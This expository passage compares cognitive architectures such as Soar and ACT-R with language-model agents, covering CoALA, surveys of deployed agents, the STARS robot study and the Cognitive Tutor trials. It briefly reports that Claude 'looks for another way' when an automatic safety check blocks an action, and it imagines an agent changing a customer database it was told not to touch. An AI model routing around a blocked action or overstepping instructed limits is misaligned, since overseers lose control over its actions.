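In both the street-camera system and TruePAL, a trained neural network recognised the objects and NARS did the reasoning. Some researchers think trained models can now do most of the reasoning too. On this view, language-model agents already fill the role that designers intended for cognitive architectures, and they acquired the abilities for it mainly by learning.

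### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument for this view is older than the agents themselves. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods able to exploit computing power win in the end, and by a large margin. (Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning.)

Computing power keeps getting cheaper, but researchers usually work as if the amount available to them were fixed. If it were, almost the only way to improve a system would be to build in what people know about the task, and this does work for a while. But over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computing power becomes available, which greatly helps search and learning but does little for hand-built knowledge. Sutton's examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

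Sutton's lesson applies easily to TacAir-Soar. On a faster computer, its 8,000 rules would fire sooner, but its simulated pilots would know nothing new. The lesson fits Soar's fixed mechanisms less well, since Soar searches in substates and learns by chunking, and Sutton favours both methods. Soar's problem was that programmers had to supply the knowledge it used to search.

Within a week, the roboticist Rodney Brooks objected in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that the learning systems had needed plenty of human ingenuity too. For example, people designed the networks behind the advances in computer vision to recognise an object wherever it appeared in the picture. This is a fair correction, but engineers could reuse that design for cats, tumours and road signs, while the Navy's trainer needed a new round of interviews before Soar's pilots could deal with air traffic control.

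### Who uses language-model agents, and for what

Programming is the clearest case. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, analysed about 400,000 sessions that about 235,000 people had with its programming agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. Users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, and coding agents are at work in over twice as large a proportion of GitHub projects as in late 2025.

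This is routine use by outsiders on a scale that no cognitive architecture has approached. The figures come from the company that sells the product. They measure use rather than the quality of the work, though few people would spend half a working week using a tool that didn't help them.

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied agents in many fields besides programming. Between April and November 2025 they interviewed the teams behind 20 systems and surveyed 306 people who build agents, concentrating on the 86 survey responses about systems in production or in a pilot. These systems covered 26 fields, most often technology (48%), finance and banking (44%) and corporate services (42%), with some systems counted under several. About a quarter served tens of thousands to more than a million people a day.

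One of the interviewed teams had an agent that prepares the paperwork clinicians need for insurance approval. Others had agents that help sales staff with customer care or help engineers sort through software faults. A delay of a few minutes is acceptable for most of these jobs, and teams whose agents took minutes said the agents were still about ten times faster than people.

Most of this work relies on the same few commercial models. Of the 20 systems, 17 use closed models from companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, and 14 use a model without training it further. Just over half of the surveyed systems have standing instructions of under 500 tokens (word fragments), less than a page of English.

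The strongest point in favour of the view is that the language model serves as the fixed architecture, and the added knowledge can be a page of plain instructions. Language-model agents are also much better at switching between tasks on request (taskability) than any architecture in Kotseruba and Tsotsos's survey. They are also strong in language and everyday knowledge, where Laird rated Soar poorly.

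### CoALA, an old vocabulary for the new agents

Some researchers describe language-model agents in terms borrowed from Soar. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) proposed a framework called CoALA and used it to sort existing agents and suggest better ones.

They start from the production rule. In its oldest form, such a rule rewrites one string of symbols as another:

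XYZ → XWZ

A language model does something similar when it receives a prompt X and adds a continuation Y:

X → X Y

A language model assigns a probability, P(Y | X), to each possible continuation Y of a text X. Sumers and colleagues therefore call it a probabilistic production system. Programmers wrote Soar's rules one at a time, while the model learned its "rules" from an enormous amount of text.

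Prompting methods then become ways of controlling which rules fire. In self-critique, for instance, the model answers a question (Q), criticises its own answer (A), and uses the criticism (C) to answer again:

Q → Q A → Q A C → Q A C A

Soar added memories and a decision procedure to its production rules, and Sumers and colleagues suggest adding roughly corresponding parts to language models.

| Part | In Soar | In a language-model agent |
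|---|---|---|
| Working memory | Facts about the current situation | Data that the agent's code keeps between calls to the model and uses to build each prompt |
| Semantic memory | Facts about the world | Documents or notes that the agent can search |
| Episodic memory | A record of past situations | Logs of earlier attempts or conversations |
| Procedural memory | Production rules | The model's weights and the agent's own code |
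| Choosing an action | Rules propose and rank operators, and a fixed procedure selects one | The model proposes actions, and the model or the code evaluates them and selects one |
| Learning a skill | Chunking turns a solved impasse into a rule | The agent saves code that worked, or further training changes the weights |

Sumers and colleagues use the example of an online shop assistant. If a customer asks for something to go with the boots they bought last month, the agent's code puts the message into working memory, finds the boots in episodic memory, and searches semantic memory for products in stock. The language model then proposes a few products and judges how well each would suit the customer. The agent recommends the best one and then saves a summary of the conversation for next time. Sumers and colleagues would let this agent write to its episodic memory but not change the stock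 list or its own code.

The closest match to chunking is Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. It writes a short program for each new task and tests it in the game. If the program works, Voyager saves it in a library for later programs to use. For example, a program for fighting zombies can call an earlier one for making a stone sword.

In the CoALA paper, Sumers and colleagues also say the older architectures lost ground because they worked only in domains that people could describe in logical terms and needed many rules written in advance. Language models ease both problems because they work with ordinary text and already contain a great deal of knowledge.

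### Where the likeness fails

CoALA has no fixed mechanisms, so it is not a cognitive architecture in the older sense. Soar, which is one, runs the same decision procedure whether it is stacking blocks or flying an F-14. With CoALA, designers choose which memories an agent needs and how it makes decisions, and many agents leave out most of the parts it describes. ReAct, an early and influential agent, has no episodic or semantic memory and considers only one action at a time.

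CoALA also contains no theory of how the human mind works. ACT-R is meant to match people's reaction times, so measuring those times can show that it is wrong. CoALA cannot be tested this way because it makes no predictions about people.

The biggest difference is where the competence comes from. Soar can't solve anything until someone adds knowledge, but a bare language model can answer questions and write programs. Most of its ability comes from training and is stored in billions of numbers that people cannot read as rules. A reviewer could trace a TacAir-Soar pilot's left turn back to an interview with an expert, but nobody can do that for a language model's output. Sumers and colleagues accept this opacity as the main disadvantage of language models compared with production systems.

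Soar also has a built-in signal for being stuck, called an impasse. A language model nearly always produces some answer, and a simple agent will act on it, but developers can add such a signal. The robot system KnowNo, for example, asks a person for help when it is too uncertain about what to do.

Fan and Lan found that modern agents have often arrived independently at mechanisms like those of the older architectures. Much of the resemblance may therefore not be inherited. Agents have also changed since 2023, when Sumers and colleagues knew of none that could learn new ways of making decisions. By July 2026, Fan and Lan could cite systems that automatically search for better workflows.

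### How much freedom deployed agents have

Most of the agents that Pan and colleagues studied have limited autonomy. Among 60 survey responses, 68% of systems take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% take fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 interviewed teams, people had laid out the workflow in advance. The insurance agent, for instance, always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. The model has some freedom within each step but cannot change the order. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in an isolated test environment with strict automatic checks.

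Seventeen of the 20 teams wrote their own control code and called the model directly, because ready-made frameworks didn't fit their company's systems, brought in more software than they needed, or broke security rules. Two teams had used a framework but dropped it for production. In the survey, however, 61% of respondents used one.

People do most of the checking. Of the 31 respondents who described their methods, 74% relied on human reviewers, 52% used a second model as a judge, and 42% used fixed rules, with some using several methods. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no set of test tasks with known answers. Code is easier to check, because software can compile it and run tests on it. The insurance team may learn of a mistake only when it leads to a lost payment or a delay for a patient.

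Reliability was the biggest worry, and most teams dealt with it by limiting the damage an agent could do. Some agents can read a company's live systems but not change them, and others serve only employees, who can spot errors more easily. One team also kept running older models alongside newer ones because an upgrade could break a workflow tuned to the old model's behavior.

These findings complicate Sutton's argument, since someone still has to write down the order of the insurance checks. This small piece of knowledge engineering makes the job close to a bounded task, much as military doctrine did for TacAir-Soar. It takes far less work than writing 8,000 rules, though, because the model can already interpret terms like "medically necessary."

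The percentages are rough because many respondents came from the researchers' own professional networks and events, and many questions had only a few dozen answers. Pan and colleagues offer the results as evidence of how teams work and don't claim to have measured how common each practice is.

The figures also describe 2025, and programming agents, at least, now work with less supervision. Claude Code used to ask people to approve its actions by default, but in August Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that an automatic check would do this by default on most plans. The check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, and when an action is blocked, Claude looks for another way. In October Anthropic extended the check to most of its Claude apps. The company reports that the check caught more dangerous commands than human reviewers did in its tests. The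 agents still have a control mechanism around the model, but a person no longer has to operate it.

### What the architecture researchers say is missing

Researchers who work on cognitive architectures mostly accept that language models are useful, but they argue that the models lack durable memory and reliable control, and that architectures have long supplied both.

The memory problem arises because a language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so an agent remembers only what its code stores and puts back into the prompt. Storing information is easy, but the agent also has to decide what to save, when to retrieve it, and what to forget. The control problem appears on long jobs. Suppose someone tells an agent to update a program without touching the customer database. Fifty steps later, that instruction is one line in a very long record, and changing the database looks like the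 quickest way to finish.

Older designs had an answer to this. In the BDI family of architectures (beliefs, desires and intentions), an agent that commits to a plan keeps it until a specific condition tells it to reconsider. Fan and Lan list this as one of five combinations of mechanisms that they could not find in any modern agent they reviewed:

- memory in which how easily the agent recalls something affects both its speed and its choice of action, as in ACT-R
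- specific kinds of impasse, each with a separate workspace for solving it and a way to save the solution, as in Soar
- a small workspace whose contents compete for attention and then reach every other part of the system, as in LIDA
- lasting commitments with rules for reconsidering them, as in BDI
- estimates of uncertainty that decide how much effort to spend and when to stop

Modern agents have most of the pieces separately, and Fan and Lan found only the combinations missing. Their list originally had a sixth entry, about choosing, checking and repairing skills, but they dropped it after finding that a system called GraSP already did all three. The remaining gaps may also be filled. Fan and Lan propose experiments to test whether filling them would make agents better, without claiming that it would, and they specify what result from each experiment would count against the idea.

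In 2025, three Soar researchers, Robert Wray, James Kirk and John Laird, catalogued "cognitive design patterns", solutions that recur in AI architectures from before the current generation of language models, and looked for the same patterns in language-model agents. They argued that a pattern many older systems needed, and that today's agents lack, is a good candidate for what to build next. This is a sensible way to find ideas, but it works only if language models run into the same difficulties as older systems. Some of the patterns may have made up for weaknesses that language models don't have.

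*Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) responds to the rival idea that language models should design their own agents. Agents designed that way may be harder to interpret, and the approach would leave out much of what researchers know about which designs suit which problems. The second drawback may be small, because a language model was probably trained on much of the same research.

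In *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) argue that four decades of research on cognitive architectures have already described the mechanisms of intelligence, and that the people now trying to build AGI aren't consulting that research. They argue mainly against a *Nature* article which holds that leading language models already meet reasonable standards for general intelligence. The article judges intelligence by performance, even though nobody can fully explain how the models acquired their abilities.

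Subasioglu and Subasioglu object that a test score mixes the ability to learn with previous exposure to the material. An intelligent adult can fail an exam in a subject they have never studied, and a model can pass one because similar questions were in its training data. This objection is close to Pei Wang's complaint about fixed sets of problems, and it has less force against tests in unfamiliar environments. Subasioglu and Subasioglu cite systems' low single-digit scores on ARC-AGI-2, but GPT-6 Astra has since done well on its successor, ARC-AGI-3. Astra did far better there when the software preserved its reasoning between requests, which does support the point about memory.

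### Language models inside Soar

Soar's developers have tried to combine the strengths of cognitive architectures and language models by letting a Soar agent consult a language model. Five of the ten 2024 publications on the Soar project's list involve language models or other generative models.

The approach goes back to the early language models. In *Integrating Diverse Knowledge Sources for Online One-shot Learning of Novel Tasks* (2022), Kirk, Wray and colleagues built an agent for a simulated office robot that combined several sources of knowledge, including instructions from a person, its own planning, and answers from GPT-3. *Exploiting Language Models as a Source of Knowledge for Cognitive Agents* (2023) describes two ways to connect an agent to a language model. Developers can use the model to fill a store of knowledge that the agent draws on, or the agent can query the model while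 it works.

*Improving Knowledge Extraction from LLMs for Task Learning through Agent Analysis* (Kirk, Wray and colleagues, 2024) reports the most informative test of direct questioning. The agent, from the same line of work as Rosie, controlled a one-armed robot in a simulated kitchen and office. It had to tidy the kitchen, put away groceries and organise the office. For each object, the agent asked a language model what the goal should be. For a mug in the dish rack, a good answer is that the mug should be in the cupboard and the cupboard closed.

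Most of the answers were of no use to the robot, and in the kitchen more than 70% would have led to failure if it had acted on them. Some contained words outside the agent's vocabulary, and others mentioned objects that weren't there or required the robot to pick up something it couldn't hold.

Kirk and colleagues developed STARS, a three-stage method. The agent first collects many possible answers from a language model. It then works through what would happen if it used each one, checking that it understands the words and can find and move the objects. When an answer fails, the agent tells the model why (for example, "No. Cannot see a cabinet.") and gets new suggestions. Finally, it asks a model to pick the most reasonable of the answers that passed.

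The table gives the share of goals completed.

| Task | Objects | Prompting alone | STARS | STARS with a person confirming goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy the kitchen | 35 | 52.5% | 77.5% | 100% |
| Store groceries | 15 | 66.7% | 94.4% | 100% |
| Organise the office | 12 | 35.7% | 92.9% | 100% |

Simple prompting also reached 100% with a person's help, but in the kitchen the person used 403 words, compared with 127 with STARS, where they mostly answered yes or no. The kitchen score was lower partly because the agent couldn't distinguish clean dishes from dirty ones. When the researchers told the model to assume that dishes on the table or counter were dirty, the score rose to 92.5%.

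When the user gave the same task again, Soar's own learning let the agent complete all of it without consulting the language model or getting any help beyond the two-word command. Architecture researchers say language models lack this kind of durable memory.

The study is weaker evidence that agents need Soar. Kirk and colleagues compared STARS with simpler prompting inside the same Soar agent, so the results show that checking the answers helps but don't test whether Soar is necessary. A language-model agent with similar checks and a file of saved solutions might do as well. The robot was simulated, and the second attempt tested memory more than transfer because it repeated the same task. The study used GPT-3 and GPT-4, which are several generations old, and a current model would probably give fewer unusable answers.

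Other projects use the language model to write the rules. In *Bootstrapping Cognitive Agents with a Large Language Model* (2024), a model wrote production rules for an agent that did chores in simulated kitchens. The agent completed most tasks with the rules it had learned, and it could handle new objects in new kitchens with very few more calls to the model. It was slower at clearing up than an agent that relied on the model throughout, because it put each object in a separate cabinet.

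Using language models to write rules for cognitive architectures could remove much of the work of knowledge engineering, but Soar's strict syntax makes this difficult, since a rule with a small mistake may not run at all. *NL2GenSym* (2025) describes a system that turns plain-language descriptions into Soar rules, runs them in Soar, and keeps the best ones as examples for later attempts. *Evaluating LLM Translation for Prompt-Enhanced ACT-R and Soar Models* (2026) examines language models as aids for writing models in both architectures.

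All of these combinations are still confined to laboratories or simulations, while plain language-model agents are in daily use. The next step would be a physical robot that works alongside people. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) proposes a design in which a language model supplies common sense and a Soar agent learns from its human partner, reasons, and integrates the parts. By August 2025 the project had done little to connect the language model to the Soar agent.

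## Does the architecture earn the result?

When a Soar agent consults a language model and does well, the success could be due to Soar, the language model, or the people who wrote the agent's rules. Older successes such as TacAir-Soar have the same problem. Its pilots depended on more than 8,000 hand-written rules, and nobody seems to have run those rules on a different system to measure how much Soar itself contributed.

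The question may be easier to answer for tutoring software. The Office of Naval Research's *Hybrid Neurocognitive Architectures for Human Systems Design* calls such software the most notable success of cognitive architectures, which the office has funded for more than 20 years. The best-known example is Cognitive Tutor, a family of programs that grew out of research on ACT-R at Carnegie Mellon University. Its builders have written frankly about what they took from ACT-R, and a large randomised trial has measured how the software and its curriculum affect students.

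### From a theory of skill to a tutor

In *Cognitive Tutors*, Anderson, Corbett and colleagues (1995) review the first ten years of their project, which they began in 1983 mainly to test ACT, the theory that psychologist John Anderson later developed into ACT-R. According to ACT, people can learn a fact by being told it, but they turn facts into skill only by solving problems. A skill is a large set of production rules, each fairly simple to learn. If that is right, a program should be able to teach a skill by giving students a short explanation and a lot of practice, while checking which rules they have learned.

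Some of the theory's predictions held up well. Anderson (2002), in *Spanning seven orders of magnitude*, reports that his group could predict how students would do on a complex problem, such as writing a function in the programming language LISP, from how well they had learned the individual rules. Skills also transferred between settings to the extent that the settings used the same rules. The LISP tutor's editor supplied much of the syntax, so its students became good at choosing code but had some trouble with syntax when they wrote without the editor.

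These results support ACT as a theory of how people learn, but they don't yet show that running the architecture inside a tutor does anything useful.

### Following a student's steps

Cognitive Tutor compares a student's actions with those its rules could produce, a method called model tracing. *Rule-Based Cognitive Modeling for Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Aleven, 2010) explains the method with a demonstration tutor for adding fractions.

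For the problem 1/6 + 3/8, the tutor has rules for each reasonable way of finding a common denominator. One finds the least common denominator, 24. Another multiplies the two denominators and gets 48. A third allows any common multiple, even 624. The tutor also has a deliberately wrong rule that adds the denominators and gets 14, because students often make this mistake.

Each time the student enters a number, the tutor runs its rules forward from the current state of the problem, looking for a chain of rules that produces that entry. An entry of 24 matches the rule for the least common denominator followed by the rule for writing down a converted denominator, so the tutor accepts it and records which rules explain it. An entry of 14 matches the wrong rule, so the tutor rejects it and tells the student that they seem to be adding the denominators but need a common multiple. If the student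 enters 9, no chain of rules fits, and the tutor can only mark it wrong.

The tutor also has to be flexible about order. Converting the two fractions takes four entries, which the student may make in any order, but the tutor won't accept the sum until the conversion is finished.

The rule that allows any common multiple would almost never pick the student's number if it chose at random. The tutor therefore gives the rule the student's answer, and the rule picks that number if it is a valid multiple. This is sensible in a tutor, but a person adding fractions has no answer supplied in advance.

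### Estimating what a student knows

The second method, knowledge tracing, keeps a running estimate of the probability that the student has mastered each skill. Pradhan, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *StanBKT*, set out the mathematics. The standard version uses four numbers for each skill:

- K, the probability that the student already knows it
- S (slip), the chance of a wrong answer from a student who knows it
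- G (guess), the chance of a right answer from a student who doesn't
- T, the chance of learning it at each practice opportunity

After a correct answer, the tutor first revises K in the light of the evidence:

K after a correct answer = K(1 − S) / [K(1 − S) + (1 − K)G]

It then allows for the chance that the student learned something from the practice:

new K = revised K + (1 − revised K) × T

For a student with K = 0.3, S = 0.1, G = 0.2 and T = 0.15, a correct answer could come from knowledge (0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27) or from a guess (0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14). The revised probability is 0.27 / 0.41, or about 0.66, and the learning step raises it to 0.71. A second correct answer raises it to 0.93 and a third to 0.99. If the tutor required 0.95, the student would move on after three correct answers in a row.

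A wrong first answer would instead have lowered K from 0.3 to about 0.05, and the learning step would have raised it only to 0.19.

The tutor uses these estimates to choose problems that exercise skills the student hasn't mastered. By default, the student moves on to the next section after mastering the current one's skills or running out of problems in it. Teachers can override this.

Pradhan and colleagues point out that different values for slipping, guessing and learning can explain the same set of answers equally well. The figure of 0.71 is therefore more useful for picking the next problem than for measuring what the student knows.

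### The RAND trial

John Pane and colleagues at the RAND Corporation tested Cognitive Tutor Algebra I with about $6 million from the US Department of Education and published the main results in 2014. The trial covered 73 high schools and 74 middle schools in seven states (Israni, Sales and Pane, 2018, *Mastery Learning in Practice*), with about 18,700 high school students and 6,800 middle school students.

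The researchers matched similar schools and randomly chose which would switch to Cognitive Tutor. The others kept their existing algebra courses, which mostly used textbooks from large publishers. Each school took part for two years, with a new group of students in the second. The researchers and Carnegie Learning, which sells the software, gave schools only the support that an ordinary customer would get, including four days of teacher training.

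Students were supposed to spend two days a week with the software and three in class with Carnegie Learning's textbook materials, so the trial compared one whole curriculum with others.

*Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra One Implemented at Scale*, a summary by the study's funder, the Institute of Education Sciences, reports no significant difference in test scores between the two groups in the first year. In the second year, students in the Cognitive Tutor high schools scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to the 58th. Middle schools showed a similar difference that year, but it was not statistically significant, possibly because there were fewer students.

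Carnegie Learning describes the same result as nearly doubling students' growth. The two descriptions are consistent if an ordinary year of algebra raises scores on this kind of test by only about 0.2 standard deviations.

The second-year gain is only slightly above the noise. The What Works Clearinghouse's *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at Scale* (2026), a government review of the trial, reports average second-year scores for grades 8 to 12 combined of 0.08 for Cognitive Tutor and −0.08 for the comparison schools, and marks the difference as not significant. The review gives the trial's design the top rating, but in a review dated December 2025 the clearinghouse said the study did not meet its standards because it had not shown that the two groups of schools were equivalent.

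The curriculum probably helped high school students modestly once schools had used it for a year. The evidence for it still seems better than the evidence for any other agent or program descended from a cognitive architecture, because it comes from ordinary schools that were randomly assigned to use the curriculum or not.

### Which part produced the gain?

RAND cautioned that the trial could not separate the effect of the software from that of the programme's overall structure, according to K-12 Dive, an education news site. For instance, teachers using Cognitive Tutor said they did more group work, which could have helped by itself.

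Anderson and colleagues had met the same difficulty years earlier in Pittsburgh. They got good results with teachers who worked closely with the project, but not by simply putting computers in classrooms. Project teachers' classes without the tutor did at least as well as other teachers' classes with it. They concluded that good results depended on combining the tutor with a prepared teacher.

The software's logs make the second-year gain harder to explain. Israni and colleagues studied them for 4,460 students in 18 of the high schools that used Cognitive Tutor.

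| Median per student | Year 1 (no significant gain) | Year 2 (gain) |
|---|---|---|
| Hours with the software | 33.5 | 23.8 |
| Problems worked | 309 | 228 |
| Sections worked | 43 | 36.5 |
| Units worked | 9 | 10 |

In the year when the curriculum worked better, students used the software less and followed its plan less closely. More schools, particularly in Texas, asked for the topics in a different order. Students finished about 81% of their sections by mastering them, down from about 85%. In Texas, the share of sections that ended because a teacher moved the student elsewhere rose from about 3% to about 14%.

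This looks bad for knowledge tracing, which is meant to keep students practising until they have mastered a skill. An earlier analysis also found that students who were more likely to master their sections may have gained less from the curriculum than others.

Other evidence points the opposite way. Israni and colleagues estimated that students did worse on the final test when teachers moved them on before they had mastered a section. Teachers chose whom to move, so the comparison wasn't randomised, but the result held up fairly well when the researchers allowed for differences they hadn't measured. The estimated effect varied a lot between classrooms. Students who attempted more sections also seem to have gained more.

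Teachers may have taught the curriculum better the second time and used the software more selectively, while the mastery system still helped the students who stayed with it. This simple explanation would fit all of the evidence. Israni and colleagues raise the possibility that schools fitted the software to students' needs better in the second year, but the logs aren't enough to tell whether they did.

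Smaller studies that change one feature at a time are more informative on this point. Anderson reports that students learned more slowly when the tutor delayed feedback by giving it on larger pieces of work, and when it said only whether an answer was right or wrong. Choosing problems by knowledge tracing also worked better than giving everyone more general practice. *Multimedia Learning with Cognitive Tutors* (2026) likewise counts step-by-step guidance and mastery-based problem selection as proven contributors.

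According to Anderson, the two features together produced gains comparable to the two standard deviations that the educational researcher Benjamin Bloom reported for human tutoring. That is about ten times the effect in the RAND trial. The figures don't measure the same thing, because that trial compared one full course with another. But most of the studies of single features came from the tutors' builders, so they are probably better evidence of which features help than of how much they help.

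### What of ACT-R runs inside the tutor?

Cognitive Tutor owes its two main features to research on ACT-R, but the software contains very little of ACT-R. Anderson warns that the tutor's production rules are "not to be confused with" those in ACT-R or Soar, which are much finer-grained. A typical tutor rule covers about ten seconds of a student's work, while a single ACT-R rule takes about 50 milliseconds (Ritter, Tehranchi and Oury, *ACT-R*, 2019).

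| | ACT-R | Cognitive Tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Small mental steps of about 50 milliseconds | Steps such as choosing a common denominator |
| Choosing a rule | The one with the highest utility, with some noise | Any chain of rules that matches the student's entry |
| Memory | Facts grow stronger with use, which makes recall faster | Records of the problem and of the boxes on the screen |
| Learning | The model strengthens its memories and combines rules | The tutor updates its estimates of what the student knows |
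| Seeing and moving | Separate modules for vision and hands | The interface reports each entry directly |

The most important difference between the architecture and the tutor may be how they choose rules. An architecture needs a mechanism for deciding what to do next, and the tutor replaces it with one that follows the student. Aleven calls this mechanism, model tracing, a new control strategy that standard production systems don't use.

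The software didn't need ACT-R to run. Aleven's fraction tutor uses Jess, a commercial programming language for rules, and his group wrote the geometry tutor in Tertle, a language it had designed for model tracing. Researchers based the early tutors on GRAPES, which Ritter and colleagues call the first true implementation of ACT, but later tutors moved away from it and reached far more students.

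Knowledge tracing has also moved away from ACT-R, the architecture it came from. It treats a skill as either known or unknown, whereas ACT-R gives memories degrees of strength. Other researchers have used it in language tutoring systems and in studies of data from ASSISTments, a separate teaching platform. They have also improved it by adding a chance that students forget what they learned. Neural networks had predicted students' answers more accurately than the original version, but Pradhan and colleagues report that adding forgetting narrows the gap on several datasets.

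Anderson and colleagues say that ACT guided the design through eight principles "loosely based" on it, such as representing a skill as rules and giving feedback during practice. The theory did influence the design, but a designer could have followed the same principles without writing any ACT-R code.

In a 2002 paper, Anderson looked for a stronger connection by asking whether ten-millisecond events, the kind that ACT-R models, can matter for a hundred-hour course. His evidence is good for ten-second steps and weaker at finer timescales. He found only "a precious few cases" where attention to finer timing had improved learning, which he blamed partly on how little anyone had tried. He still expected finer timing to be useful because it might show whether a student had mastered a step and how well they would remember it.

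Anderson also quotes Newell on a possible reason for the gap. Newell thought that the longer a task takes, the more people's behaviour depends on their goals and knowledge and the less on the underlying architecture. If he was right, an application that works in ten-second steps may need very little architecture.

If Aleven is right, cognitive science deserves more credit. He argues that a tutor should divide a skill as the mind does, because its estimates would then be more accurate and its choice of problems better. For instance, it should have separate rules for the different ways of finding a common denominator if students learn them separately. In 2010 he noted that nobody had tested this claim.

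### The work behind the rules

Much of what remains is hand-written knowledge. Anderson says a typical course has about 500 rules. Aleven reports about 665 rules for only three units of the geometry tutor, on angles, circles and quadrilaterals. The angles unit alone teaches 17 theorems, and the tutor has to follow students who apply them in different orders or use one in place of another.

The rules don't cover everything a student does. The fraction tutor calls an ordinary function to work out the least common denominator, because the designers assume students already know how. The programming tutors don't model how a student reads the wording of a problem, because Anderson and colleagues thought that was too much to attempt. Instead, they gave the tutors a ready-made representation of the goal, and admitted it was hard to avoid building part of the solution into it.

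Earlier rules also save less work than one might hope. The geometry model was the third that Carnegie Mellon researchers developed for that subject. The first two dealt with proofs, and the researchers wrote a new one when US curriculum guidelines put more emphasis on solving problems.

Aleven cites an estimate that an intelligent tutoring system takes 200 to 300 hours of highly skilled labour for each hour of instruction. Better authoring tools have since reduced this for rule-based tutors. Other savings come from dropping the rules, either by comparing students' work with stored examples of solutions, as example-tracing tutors do, or by checking answers against a list of constraints.

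This result weakens the case for the architecture. Rule-based tutors may teach better and so justify the extra work, but only a comparison on the same lessons would show whether they do.

### The tutor today

Cognitive Tutor's mathematics software is now called MATHia. More than 500,000 middle and high school students use it each year, according to the Institute of Education Sciences' *MATHia*, which describes a five-year grant that began in 2021. The grant paid for connecting MATHia to UpGrade, a platform that lets researchers randomly assign students different versions of a lesson within teaching software and compare the results. Such trials would be a good way to measure what each part of the tutor adds.

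The evidence for the product as a whole is older. Carnegie Learning's marketing still leads with the RAND trial, which tested software from more than a decade ago. The company also cites a 2021 study by Student Achievement Partners, an education non-profit. According to Carnegie Learning's announcement, students who completed more of MATHia did better in algebra. But the researchers analysed existing data, and students who finish more work may already be more diligent or better taught.

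Carnegie Learning has since added MATHstream, which it presented alongside MATHia in a 2025 review of teaching materials in Texas. *Personalizing Math Instruction At Scale*, from J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, describes such a trial of MATHstream with struggling middle school students. A good result would support Carnegie Learning's teaching methods, but it would be weak evidence for ACT-R, whose connection to the result is less direct.

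### Borrowing one equation or one component

Some software takes a single piece from an architecture. SlimStampen, a program for memorising facts developed at the University of Groningen, schedules practice with ACT-R's equation for memory. The basic equation gives a fact's strength, or activation (B), from the time since each occasion on which the learner met it (t₁, t₂ and so on):

B = ln(t₁⁻ᵈ + t₂⁻ᵈ + … + tₙ⁻ᵈ)

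The decay rate, d, is usually 0.5. Each occasion adds some strength, which fades quickly at first and then more slowly.

Suppose a program presents a fact again whenever the fact's activation falls to −2.3, with time measured in seconds. That happens 100 seconds after the first presentation, about 6 minutes after the second, and about 11 minutes after the third. The familiar advice to space out practice follows from the equation, which also gives the length of each gap.

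ACT-R also contributes a link between recall speed and forgetting. Ritter and colleagues explain that recall is faster when activation is higher, so a slow correct answer suggests that the memory is close to fading. A program can use this to estimate how quickly a particular learner forgets a particular fact. Anderson hoped this kind of fine timing would help teaching.

It uses only one equation, and none of ACT-R's goals, rules or vision. The right comparison is with a box of flashcards, where cards the learner gets right move to a compartment that is reviewed less often. The box also spaces out practice, with almost no theory of memory behind it. The equation deserves credit only for what learners remember beyond what they would have remembered using the box.

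Grok is a fault detector based on Numenta's HTM, which learns the usual sequence of readings from a sensor or computer and reports departures from it. That is only one of the abilities a cognitive architecture is supposed to combine, so Grok could be an excellent product without showing that the combination works.

In *Using Hierarchical Temporal Memory to Detect City Infrastructure Anomalies*, Liu, Liu and Zhang (2020) ran a small test of HTM on five sensors that measured the alignment of a well. They got more consistently accurate results when they gave HTM the change between readings instead of the readings themselves. The algorithm was the same both times, so the improvement came from how they prepared the data, not from the algorithm. Crediting HTM with the rest of the accuracy would require testing a much simpler detector on the same changes, such as one that raises an alarm when a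 change is unusually large.

### Same model, different scaffold

In language-model agents, the scaffold of memory, tools and control code around the model is the equivalent of the architecture. Its effect is easier to test than ACT-R's effect in a tutor, because researchers can hold the model fixed and change the scaffold.

GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 recently rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with a better scaffold. The scaffold worked by keeping the model's own reasoning, so it probably added very little knowledge about the environments.

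The experiments with the simulated kitchen robot are less useful here. They varied how the agent prompted a language model and checked its answers, but the agent always ran in Soar, so Soar's own contribution to the results remains unknown.

Astra's score doesn't divide neatly into 62.7 points from the model and 37.2 from the scaffold, because the scaffold would score nothing without a model, and a weaker model might gain either more or less from having its reasoning preserved. To separate the two contributions, researchers need to test at least two models with each of at least two scaffolds. They could reasonably credit the gain to the better scaffold if it helped both models by about the same amount, but to the pairing if it helped only one.

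The comparison is also easy to bias. Someone who has spent months adjusting a scaffold for one model will usually find that performance drops without it. A fair test would tune the version without the scaffold just as much and give it the same tools and computing budget.

### Two tests that would settle the credit

The first test is to run the same knowledge without the architecture. Cognitive Tutor has come close to this by accident, since its rules also work in languages that aren't based on a theory of the mind. For TacAir-Soar, programmers would have to translate its 8,000 rules for a rule engine like Jess and run the same missions with it.

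The pilots might fly worse at first, because Soar automatically withdraws a proposed action when the facts behind it change, and the programmers would have to reproduce that. The extra hours they spent, along with any failures they couldn't fix, would be a fair measure of Soar's contribution. If the translation were easy and the pilots flew just as well, nearly all the credit would belong to the experts and the people who interviewed them.

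The second test is to keep the architecture, change the task and count the labour. The Navy's air traffic control trainer would have been a good opportunity, because its developers started with working pilots and had to interview experts again. A useful record would include the hours spent interviewing, writing rules and fixing faults. A rival team would also need to do the same job with ordinary tools, since programmers get faster with practice whatever they use.

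Tutors would be a cheaper place to start. Two teams could each build ten hours of lessons on the same topic, one with production rules and one with example tracing, and schools could randomly assign students to one version or the other. The teams could then repeat the exercise with a second topic. The production rules would be worth using if the rule-based team needed far fewer hours of work the second time and the other team did not, or if the rule-based team's students learned enough more to justify the cost.

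## Do results in controlled settings predict results in use?

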